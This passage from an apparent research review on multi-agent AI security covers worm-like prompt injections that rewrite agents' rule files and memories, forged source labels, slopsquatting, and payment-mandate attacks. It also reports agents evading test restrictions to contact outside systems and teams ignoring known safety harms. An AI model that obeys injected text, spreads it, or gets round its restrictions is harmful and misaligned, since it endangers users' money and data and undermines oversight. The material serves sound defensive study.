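where an agent writes tainted content to a file *f*, a model later reads *f* into its context, and that model then takes a high-risk action. (The symbol ≺ means "comes before".) Their point is that ordinary permissions don't capture this danger. Reading a file usually raises concerns about secrecy, while writing to it raises concerns about tampering. For an agent, reading is itself a form of tampering, because what it reads changes how it decides what to do next.

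Zha and Wang found 31 files or other stores across the three frameworks that could carry an injection in this way. The software loaded 26 of them into the part of the context meant for the user's requests and 5 into the system prompt. Models complied more often with text in the user's part than in the system prompt, though Zha and Wang report the rates only as "high" and "lower".

Lee and Tiwari's other experiment shows how much persistence can matter. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents who chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A model rated importance from 1 to 10. It gave the planted text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the text also included an instruction to give it the top rating, the model rated it 10 every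 time and every agent became infected.

This took 4.7 turns on average for 10 agents and about 11 turns for 50. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so 10 agents need at least four turns and 50 need at least six. The average for the 10-agent town was close to that minimum.

In the invoice system, an attacker's account number saved to shared memory could also misdirect later payments, even if the supplier's next invoice contained no injected instructions.

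### AgentWorm

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts three worms among 36 attacks and demonstrations. One, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations.

An OpenClaw agent keeps its operating rules in text files that it can edit. The software loads these files into the system prompt at the start of every session. In the attack, an infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to add the worm's text to its rules. The second agent's next session then begins with the attacker's task, and its new rules include an instruction to pass the text on to others in the chat. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the text entered the file, the task ran after a restart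 and the agent passed the text on.

The experiment covered three routes of infection. The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or send the text directly. Each route was tested on five models with three harmful tasks (collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker), with 50 trials of each combination. The attack succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials.

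That figure is based on up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The average on the first attempt was about 46%.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Retrying the attack raised its success rate less than it would have if the attempts were independent. A single attempt against GLM-5 succeeded 48% of the time. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time, but the actual figure was only 56%. Part of the reason is that each rate averages over easy and hard versions of the attack, and a model that reliably refuses the hard versions will keep refusing them.

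Attacks through the marketplace succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even GLM-5, which resisted most of the other attacks, accepted the malicious add-on in 90% of trials. Success also appeared to depend on the harmful task, ranging from 69% for collecting information to 57% for fetching further orders. With 750 trials of each, that gap is too large to be chance, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task made no difference.

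Ninety chains of infection, each followed for up to five hops, tested how far the worm could spread without help. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through the marketplace, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A web page or an add-on stays the same however many agents fetch it, but each model rewrote the direct messages, so a coordinator's directive could end up as a suggestion from a peer. The hop tests appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default and its most easily infected model, so other models would probably produce shorter chains.

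Once the text was in the rules file, no agent removed it. It was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials checked. An agent could also spread the worm without doing the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 ran the task in 48% of trials but passed the text on in 55%, so a company that watched only for harmful actions would have missed some of the agents that were spreading it.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the marketplace attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform that scans add-ons for suspicious commands. The attack succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. The scanner and the platform's other differences lowered the success rate, but the weakness isn't unique to OpenClaw.

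The paper's projection for all 40,000 installations deserves more caution. Suppose each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle and succeeds with probability *p*, while owners clean up a fraction *γ* of the infected agents. In the paper's model, the infected share settles at

1 − ln(1/(1 − *γ*)) / ln(1 + *kp*).

With *k* = 5, Kimi-K2.5's 40% success rate and a 5% clean-up rate, this comes to about 95%. Cleaning up half the infected agents every cycle would still leave 37% infected. But the 40% comes from trials with up to three attempts at persuasion, and the model assumes that every infected agent can make that many attempts on each of five others in every cycle. The trials also had no people in the chat who might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real outbreak would be slower.

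### Does the arrangement of the agents matter?

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of arranging agents, using a benchmark of 300 attacks of six types, 50 of them indirect injections. The attacks targeted teams of four agents working in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. The ten models, all old by now, were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3.

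In teams built with AutoGen, indirect injections succeeded on average in 27% of cases when an orchestrator ran the team, 52% when each agent chose who went next, and 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. With GPT-4o, the rate was 8% under an orchestrator and 50% in a fixed order.

Kavathekar and colleagues classed 90% of GPT-4o's results under the orchestrator as failed attempts and only 2% as refusals, which suggests that the orchestrator was rarely catching the attacks. An attack that fails because the team is bad at carrying it out may well succeed once the models improve.

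*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) varies the architecture more systematically but studies a different threat, in which the attacker is a user who openly asks for something harmful. It compares 13 configurations in three settings (a web browser, a desktop computer and a programming environment), changing the agents' roles, who could talk to whom and what each could remember.

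On the browser benchmark, BrowserART, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. An orchestrator with four specialists, one each for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking, completed 31%, and an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. But an orchestrator that delegated everything to one general-purpose agent completed 3% to 5%, depending on how it handed over the work. Four specialists in a mesh completed 7%.

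Hagag and colleagues think specialists comply more because each sees only a fragment of the task. An agent told only to click a button has little reason to refuse, whereas the agents in the mesh could all see the goal. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the architecture made a difference, not why.

No arrangement was safest in every environment. In the programming environment, the single agent completed 9% of harmful tasks, the star 18% and a chain 43%. The chain was also the riskiest of these arrangements on the desktop, at 16% compared with 5% for the single agent, but with only 44 tasks, that means seven tasks compared with two. Using a stronger model made more difference than changing the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any configuration, and none of the programming ones.

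These results apply to prompt injection only by analogy. When the user is malicious, the orchestrator receives the whole harmful request and can refuse it. In case A, the employee's request is innocent, and the orchestrator never sees the hostile text. The difficulty of judging a fragment of a task probably applies to both. "Pay $18,400 to this account" is a normal instruction for the payment agent, which has no way to tell what is wrong with this one.

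Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem either. The browser team with four specialists completed 98% of its harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a developer who measured only performance would have chosen the riskier design.

### Messages from outside agents

The agents described so far work together because someone connected them. Agents may also come across or seek out agents that belong to other people. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 some of its experimental agents had got around their restrictions, set up unauthorised communication channels and accessed systems outside their test environment.

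OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests prompted by this incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI examined the written reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a sample of runs on similar hacking problems, and found speculation about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of the runs. For GPT-6 Astra, such speculation appeared in under 4% of runs, and the model arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. GPT-6 Astra also resists injections better when working alone.

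In another test, each model had a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts encouraged actions such as disclosing private information or approving improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in almost every run. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

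GPT-6 Astra's result is encouraging for agents that meet strangers, but less informative about teams like the one in the invoice system. None of these tests measured how often agents communicate with others working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, although OpenAI had noticed this internally. An agent can do its job while being suspicious of a stranger's message board, but the payment agent can't do its job if it ignores the orchestrator.

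## Do hallucinations grow or fade as agents pass work on?

The payment agent has to rely on what the other agents tell it, which can be false even without an attacker, like the invented account number in case B. How often such errors reach the bank depends on how often models make things up and how often a later agent notices.

### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

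The paper blames both stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. The argument about this stage starts from a task that is easier than writing, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can take the test if we say that it accepts a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

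writing error rate ≥ 2 × (test error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the probability they should have had must have gone to false ones, apart from two correction terms. These terms, |*V*|/|*E*| and *δ*, are usually small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities above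 1/|*E*| up or down.

Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. The paper shows, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure holds only for very large training sets, because the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from it, where *N* is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

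Some errors come from how models read text rather than from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Models read tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, and a related model that spelled the word out first got it right. Writing 4417 for 4471 may be a similar error.

The second stage of training should teach models to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The 2026 version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual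 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to a threshold of 75%. The threshold for a payment should be much higher. If asking the supplier costs the company $10 and a wrong payment loses $18,400, the reading agent should record a number without asking only if it is at least 99.95% sure.

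Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated, even with better scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, which seems to include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. The second definition is more useful for payments, because an agent that leaves the account number blank doesn't send money to the wrong person.

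I find the incentive argument's practical side less settled than its mathematics.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate models' answers during training often prefer confident ones. New benchmarks would not change that preference, and nobody has shown how much of today's hallucination comes from raters' preferences and how much from benchmarks.

Case B is like an exam question that can't be left blank, because the record has a field for an account number and there is no pattern from which the model could infer the number.

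### From one agent to the next

Once the invented number is in the record, the checking agent might copy it unchanged, soften it to "account number to be confirmed", or correct it by going back to the email. It might also add to the error by reporting that the invoice "matches our records" when it compared only the goods and the amount. The orchestrator would then have two reports that seem to support the number.

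A simple model shows when errors grow and when they fade. Let *h* be the share of claims that are false at one step, *c* the chance that the next agent corrects a false claim, and *e* the chance that it spoils a true one. The share at the next step is

*h*′ = (1 − *c*)*h* + *e*(1 − *h*).

Over many steps, the share of false claims approaches *e*/(*c* + *e*) wherever it starts. If each agent corrects half the false claims it receives and makes 2% of the true ones false, the share settles at about 3.8%. Passing work through these agents would therefore reduce errors if the first agent is wrong 10% of the time, but increase them if it is wrong 1% of the time. For the account number in case B, *c* is close to zero because only the reading agent sees the email.

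### Three models revising one answer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, described hallucination with a similar equation and measured it in 1,250 responses from 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and the ten topics ranged from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

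Software split each response into single claims and compared them with verified facts about the topic using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model also classified each claim as supported, fabricated or contradictory. The final hallucination score, from 0 to 1, combined the embedding comparison with the model's classifications.

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell 36%, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The amplification factor, the last score divided by the first, was 0.64, compared with 0.84 in the two-agent chains. But factual accuracy, which measures how well the claims agree with the reference facts, also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

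The hallucination score and accuracy can both fall because a cautious agent tones down true statements along with false ones. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which eight are correct and score 0 for hallucination, and two are invented and score 1. Its average hallucination score is 0.2 and its accuracy is 80%. The next agent turns both invented claims and one correct claim into vague statements that score 0.3 each and match no reference fact. The hallucination score falls to 0.09, but accuracy falls to 70%.

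The claim-by-claim results fit this explanation. Across all handoffs, agents corrected 35% of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked and weakened another 19%. They left 21% as unchanged hallucinations and made 7% worse. They deleted 11% and "overcorrected" 4%, meaning they spoiled or needlessly removed true claims.

Under the paper's formula, even a claim identical to a reference fact can score above zero, so a score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of claims were false. Embeddings can also miss small but important differences. "Pay the account ending 4471" and "pay the account ending 4417" have almost the same embedding, and a sentence and its negation may too. The language-model judge might catch a wrong account number, but only if it has the right one to compare.

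A larger problem is that the main experiment seems to have used the models in the same order every time. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first agents' average to six decimal places, and LLaMA's matches the last agents' average in the three-agent chains. Some of the improvement could therefore come from ending with a model that scores better on this measure.

Another comparison, of six orderings of the models, helps separate the two effects. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and had only the prompt to work from, so going last still lowered its score by about a fifth. Revision appears to help, though probably by less than the headline 36%.

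### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can plant a known error and follow it from agent to agent. Jamshidi and colleagues describe such a test in their set-up but report no results from it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a false statement in the first agent's standing instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. When agents were arranged in a chain, the share rose in steps as each agent picked up the error from the one before.

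The paper's model also explains why an error can spread faster when agents hear from several others. If each neighbour independently has a 20% chance of persuading an agent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 59%, by the same arithmetic as for an attacker's repeated attempts. However, developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so an error planted in those instructions probably spreads more easily than an ordinary hallucination.

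### Separate and coordinated agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that errors fade. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same total budget for reasoning. The independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator checked the agents' work before combining it.

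The 17.2 figure measures extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the systems' logs. It can't be an increase in failed tasks, because single agents already failed 53.4% of them. Independent agents failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many, and centralised teams failed 53.7%, or 1.01 times as many. Once the researchers accounted for factors such as efficiency, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance.

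*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about how often teams fail, which makes the distinction easy to lose. The theorem assumes that each of *n* agents handles a separate subtask and errs with probability *p*, and that any uncaught error spoils the result. The team's chance of failure is then at most *n* times *p*. Four agents with a 5% error rate would fail as a team 18.5% of the time, or 4.9% if an orchestrator caught three quarters of their errors. A single agent doing all four subtasks would also have four chances to make a mistake. The theorem's amplification can never exceed the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine, so their 17.2 must be a different quantity.

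Kim and colleagues measured factual errors directly and found a similar pattern to Jamshidi and colleagues. Teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more.

| Study | Arrangement | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Three agents revise the same answer | Hallucination score, last ÷ first | 0.64 |
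| Kim and colleagues | Teams that check their work | Factual errors, compared with a single agent | 22.7% fewer |
| Kim and colleagues | Independent agents | Factual errors, compared with a single agent | 4.6% more |
| Kim and colleagues | Independent agents | Failed tasks, team ÷ single agent | 1.18 |
| Kim and colleagues | Independent agents | Extra work from coordination failures | 17.2 times |

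The task matters as much as the arrangement. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams scored 0.631 and a single agent scored 0.349. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting problems from the game Minecraft, the teams scored 0.282 and a single agent scored 0.568. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The teams assigned recipe research and inventory checks to separate agents, and used up their budget on messages. Checking didn't always reduce errors either. Centralised teams reduced numerical errors to 18.3%, from 20.9–24.1% for single agents, but teams that combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents raised them to 26.4% as rounding errors spread.

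The invoice system has an orchestrator, but its agents don't revise each other's answers, so the average improvements in the table are weak evidence about case B.

### Why agents in teams check less

Giving another agent the email would help only if that agent compared it with the record. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams often skip such checks. For each of five Claude models, the researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on that model.

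In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

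The teams' programs caught fewer cases, and using a stronger model didn't reliably make a team safer. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

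Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else.

A statistical analysis tested how much of the single agents' advantage this behaviour could explain. The advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to 18 points after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, and to 17 after accounting for whether any agent found harm. Adding whether any agent tried to fix the problem reduced it to 4. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to find one.

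The analysis shows a correlation, and the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well on the news task. But the explanation fits the remedy that worked best, in which the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file. Neither a group chat nor extra reviewers reliably closed the gap.

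These experiments measured safety decisions, not hallucinations, but case B has the same gap in responsibility, since no agent has the job of confirming the account number.

### When an invented name becomes an attack

Some hallucinations create an opening for an attacker. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. A coding agent may request a plausible-sounding package that doesn't exist. Normally the download fails, and the error message reveals the mistake. But in an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models ordinary programming questions, collects the package names they hallucinate, and registers a malicious package under one of those names. The next agent that hallucinates the name will download the attacker's code with no error.

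The attack depends on models inventing the same thing repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong birthday each time, which would be little use to an attacker. Package names are easier to predict because they follow conventions, such as joining the name of a well-known tool to the job the package does. If a model suggests the same invented name in one request out of 10,000, a million requests would produce about 100 chances to install the attacker's code. The account number in case B is much harder to exploit, since the attacker would need a bank to assign them the number the model would invent.

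In a team, one agent might list the packages that a program needs and another might install them. If the first agent invents a package name, the second can catch the error by checking that the package exists. Once an attacker registers that name, however, the check succeeds. A list of approved packages, enforced by ordinary code, would block the installation in both cases.

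## What do signatures, access limits and sandboxes stop?

Most conventional security, like a list of approved packages, works even when every model on the team is wrong. Companies developed it long before they had agents, to stop attacks like the stolen token in case C. How much it helps against a hidden line in an invoice or an invented account number depends on what each measure guarantees.

### The guarantee behind each measure

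An encrypted channel scrambles messages between two computers so that anyone in between cannot read them or alter them unnoticed. The protection ends when the message arrives. Authentication establishes who is at the other end. The caller may present a secret, such as the payment agent's access token, or show that it holds a private key without revealing it.

A digital signature stays attached to the message after it arrives. The sender has a private key *sk*, and everyone else has the matching public key *pk*. The sender's software computes a signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver's software runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*). The check fails if anyone has changed *m* at all or signed it with a different key. A successful check therefore means that someone holding *sk* signed this exact message, but not that the message is true. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) notes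 that A2A messages don't have this protection yet, although agent cards can be signed.

A provenance record lists where a piece of content came from and which agents have handled it since. If each agent signs its entry, others can't change that entry later without detection.

Other measures limit what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. Least privilege gives each agent only the tools and data its role needs, and Chu adds that the agent should lose them when the task ends. Network limits restrict which addresses an agent's machine can contact. A sandbox lets an agent run code without access to the rest of the computer.

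| Measure | Case A: hidden line in an invoice | Case B: invented account number | Case C: stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted channel | No effect on an email altered before it was sent on | No effect | Hides the token on the network, but not on the server |
| Authentication | No effect | No effect | Fails, because the token is the proof of identity |
| Signatures | Only the supplier's own signature would expose the change | No effect | Would help if the bank required a key that the intruder couldn't copy |
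| Provenance record | Traces the number to the email | Shows that the number has no source | Shows that no agent ordered the payment |
| Least privilege | Helps if it restricts who the agent can pay | Helps if it restricts who the agent can pay | Helps if the bank enforces the restriction |
| Network limits | No effect, because the bank is a permitted address | No effect, for the same reason | Help if the bank accepts the token only from the company's machines |
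| Sandbox | No effect | No effect | May keep an intruder in one agent away from the token |

A supplier's signature would help in case A because the attacker altered a genuine invoice. It would fail if the attacker had taken over the supplier's computer and signing key. The company would also have to turn away every supplier that doesn't sign its invoices.

Case C shows why it matters where a limit is enforced. The intruder calls the bank directly, so the company's software would never get to check a list of approved accounts, and the bank would have to hold the list instead.

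### Valid signatures on an unintended payment

Google's AP2 uses signed mandates to show that a user authorised a purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which came out in April 2026 and lets an agent shop while the user is away. The user signs an open mandate containing limits, such as a maximum price. When the shopping agent finds a product, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment provider check that the signatures are valid, that the mandates refer to the same checkout, and that the purchase is within the user's limits.

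In the researchers' example, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50, and the merchant is malicious. The shopping agent has a sub-agent that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. The attack then goes as follows:

1. An update to the sub-agent's prompt loosens its rule, so that it accepts departures from the request if the context seems to justify them.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
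3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The approval screen describes the $80 as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the shopping agent signs the closed mandate.

Every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit. The signatures would have exposed any change to the limit after the user approved it, but the merchant had got it raised before then.

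This attack has to deceive the user as well as the model, because the $80 was on the user's screen. It also needs the loosened prompt. Aviv and colleagues built their own system for the demonstrations because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They catalogued 48 threats and rated 8 high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Eight other raters put threats in the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

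The proposed fixes for the camera attack don't involve stronger signatures. Ordinary code would enforce the sub-agent's rule, and text from a merchant could supply a price but never raise a limit. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, reject it if it exceeded the user's limit, and state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid.

In another of their demonstrations, the defence needs a signature from a party the attacker doesn't control. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent. In AP2's reference implementation, that agent fills in an unsigned field of risk data, so the fraudster enters a low risk score and claims that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The payment provider then skips the check. Having the shopping agent sign the field wouldn't help, because the fraudster controls the agent. Aviv and colleagues would accept the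 data only from an authorised source, such as the software that obtains the user's consent.

### Evidence the sender did not write

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) extends that idea to ordinary messages between agents. Ghosh notes that "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie", so the protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, requires an agent to back up a claim with a record that someone else made.

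The agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service, which holds all the keys and adds a record of each call to a log that the agent can't edit. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result. If the agent later tells a colleague that the tests passed, its message includes the relevant record and a short proof that the record is in the log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of its records in pairs until one remains. A proof for a log of *n* records therefore needs only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or about 20 for a million records. The receiver marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the agent's own report of a result as proof.

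This rule also covers one kind of hallucination, in which an agent reports that a failed tool call succeeded. In Ghosh's tests, all 72 claims that rested only on the sender's report were classified as unproven.

Ghosh's benchmark has 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals, and 712 of them contain a lie. Ghosh compared PCM with models of existing protocols, built from their specifications:

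| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with a signed agent card | 712 |
| Signed web requests with protection against replays | 682 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
| AP2 mandates, log receipts and signed web requests together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five of them, the sender cited tests that had passed, although the code had since changed and the same tests had then failed. PCM was also stricter with honest messages, accepting 69 of 83 outright, marking 12 as unproven and rejecting 2.

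The comparison favours PCM, since Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies. AP2, for example, could not catch the 450 lies about tests, websites and files, because its mandates cover only what a user has authorised. The results still show that more signatures from the sender cannot replace an independent record. But PCM requires trust in whoever runs the signing service. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) makes the same point about proof checks in general, which reject invalid proofs but can accept a false claim from a compromised signer if it satisfies every rule.

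None of PCM's four claim types covers whether a given account number appears in a given email. Adding such a type would distinguish the first two versions of the wrong payment. The claim would fail in case B, where the email contains no account number, but the receiver would mark it as proven in case A, where the email contains the attacker's number.

*Signed but Not Safe* found the same limit. In its system, a model extracts the requirements from a user's request, and software signs the list so that later agents can't drop or change them. Each requirement must quote the request word for word. This check and a format check removed 10 of 149 extracted items. But a requirement that quotes a sentence an attacker planted in the request also passes the quotation check. Of the remaining 139 items, 54 quoted the request accurately but turned a preference into a strict requirement. The paper recommends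 extracting requirements only from authenticated user input, or asking the user to confirm the list before it is signed.

Provenance is also harder to check after an agent rewrites what it read. *AGATE* (2026), which traces the content of each action back to its source, had trouble when agents rewrote a value or reused content for legitimate reasons.

### Labels that anyone can write

Many systems record a message's source by adding a note, in plain words, to tell the model that the message comes from another agent and is untrusted. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker writes a competing note.

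The targets were three agent programs (OpenClaw, Hermes and Claude Code), each running on five Chinese models. The attacking agent connected over A2A with a valid credential, so authentication would not have blocked it. It asked the target to install a tool that would send back a secret file. A weak label identified the message only as having arrived over A2A, while a strong label included instructions for the model not to follow the message's instructions or disclose secrets. In some runs, the attacker began the message with a line claiming the message came directly from the user.

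The table gives the share of runs in which the model didn't refuse outright. Each figure covers 100 runs.

| Program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label and forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 52% |

On Claude Code, one forged line undid most of the strong label's benefit. With the forgery in place, the weak label did about as well as the strong one, at 49%. The small drop on OpenClaw could easily be due to chance.

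The size of the labels' benefit is uncertain, because Han tested the unlabelled and labelled versions on different days. When Han ran both within one day, on a smaller scale, the weak label improved the results by only 10 to 17 percentage points, which could be chance. The strong label also led to refusals of harmless requests. On Claude Code, the model GLM-5.3 completed all 20 requests to register a calculator tool when they had no label, but refused all 20 with the strong label.

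An agent's memory had more influence than the labels. In four combinations that Han tested on DeepSeek's model, 40% of runs had no refusal when the agent had no relevant memory. That share rose to 81% with a note that a similar task had succeeded, and fell to 6% with a note that one had failed.

A signature that ordinary code verifies would expose the forged line, because the attacker doesn't have the user's key. Han limits the findings to labels that a model reads. The attacker in the experiments used only one fixed line, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

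### Four defences against fourteen routes

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signatures and access limits side by side. Their system had six agents that analysed company filings: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it by 14 routes in four groups:

- Direct injection, with three routes, overrides the orchestrator's instructions, imitates system text or redefines the task.
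- Indirect injection, with four, uses documents, responses from other software, altered data fields and tool descriptions.
- Inter-agent injection, also with four, uses messages that contain instructions, imitate system messages, request work outside the normal chain of delegation, or are so long that they push the receiver's own instructions out of its context window.
- Cascading injection, with three, makes the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, corrupts the combined result or stops a compromised task from ending.

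Paul and Nandy ran 50 attack texts for each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate of the three models. When the only protection was instructions in the prompts, the rates ranged from 16% for redefining the user's task to 48% for poisoned documents.

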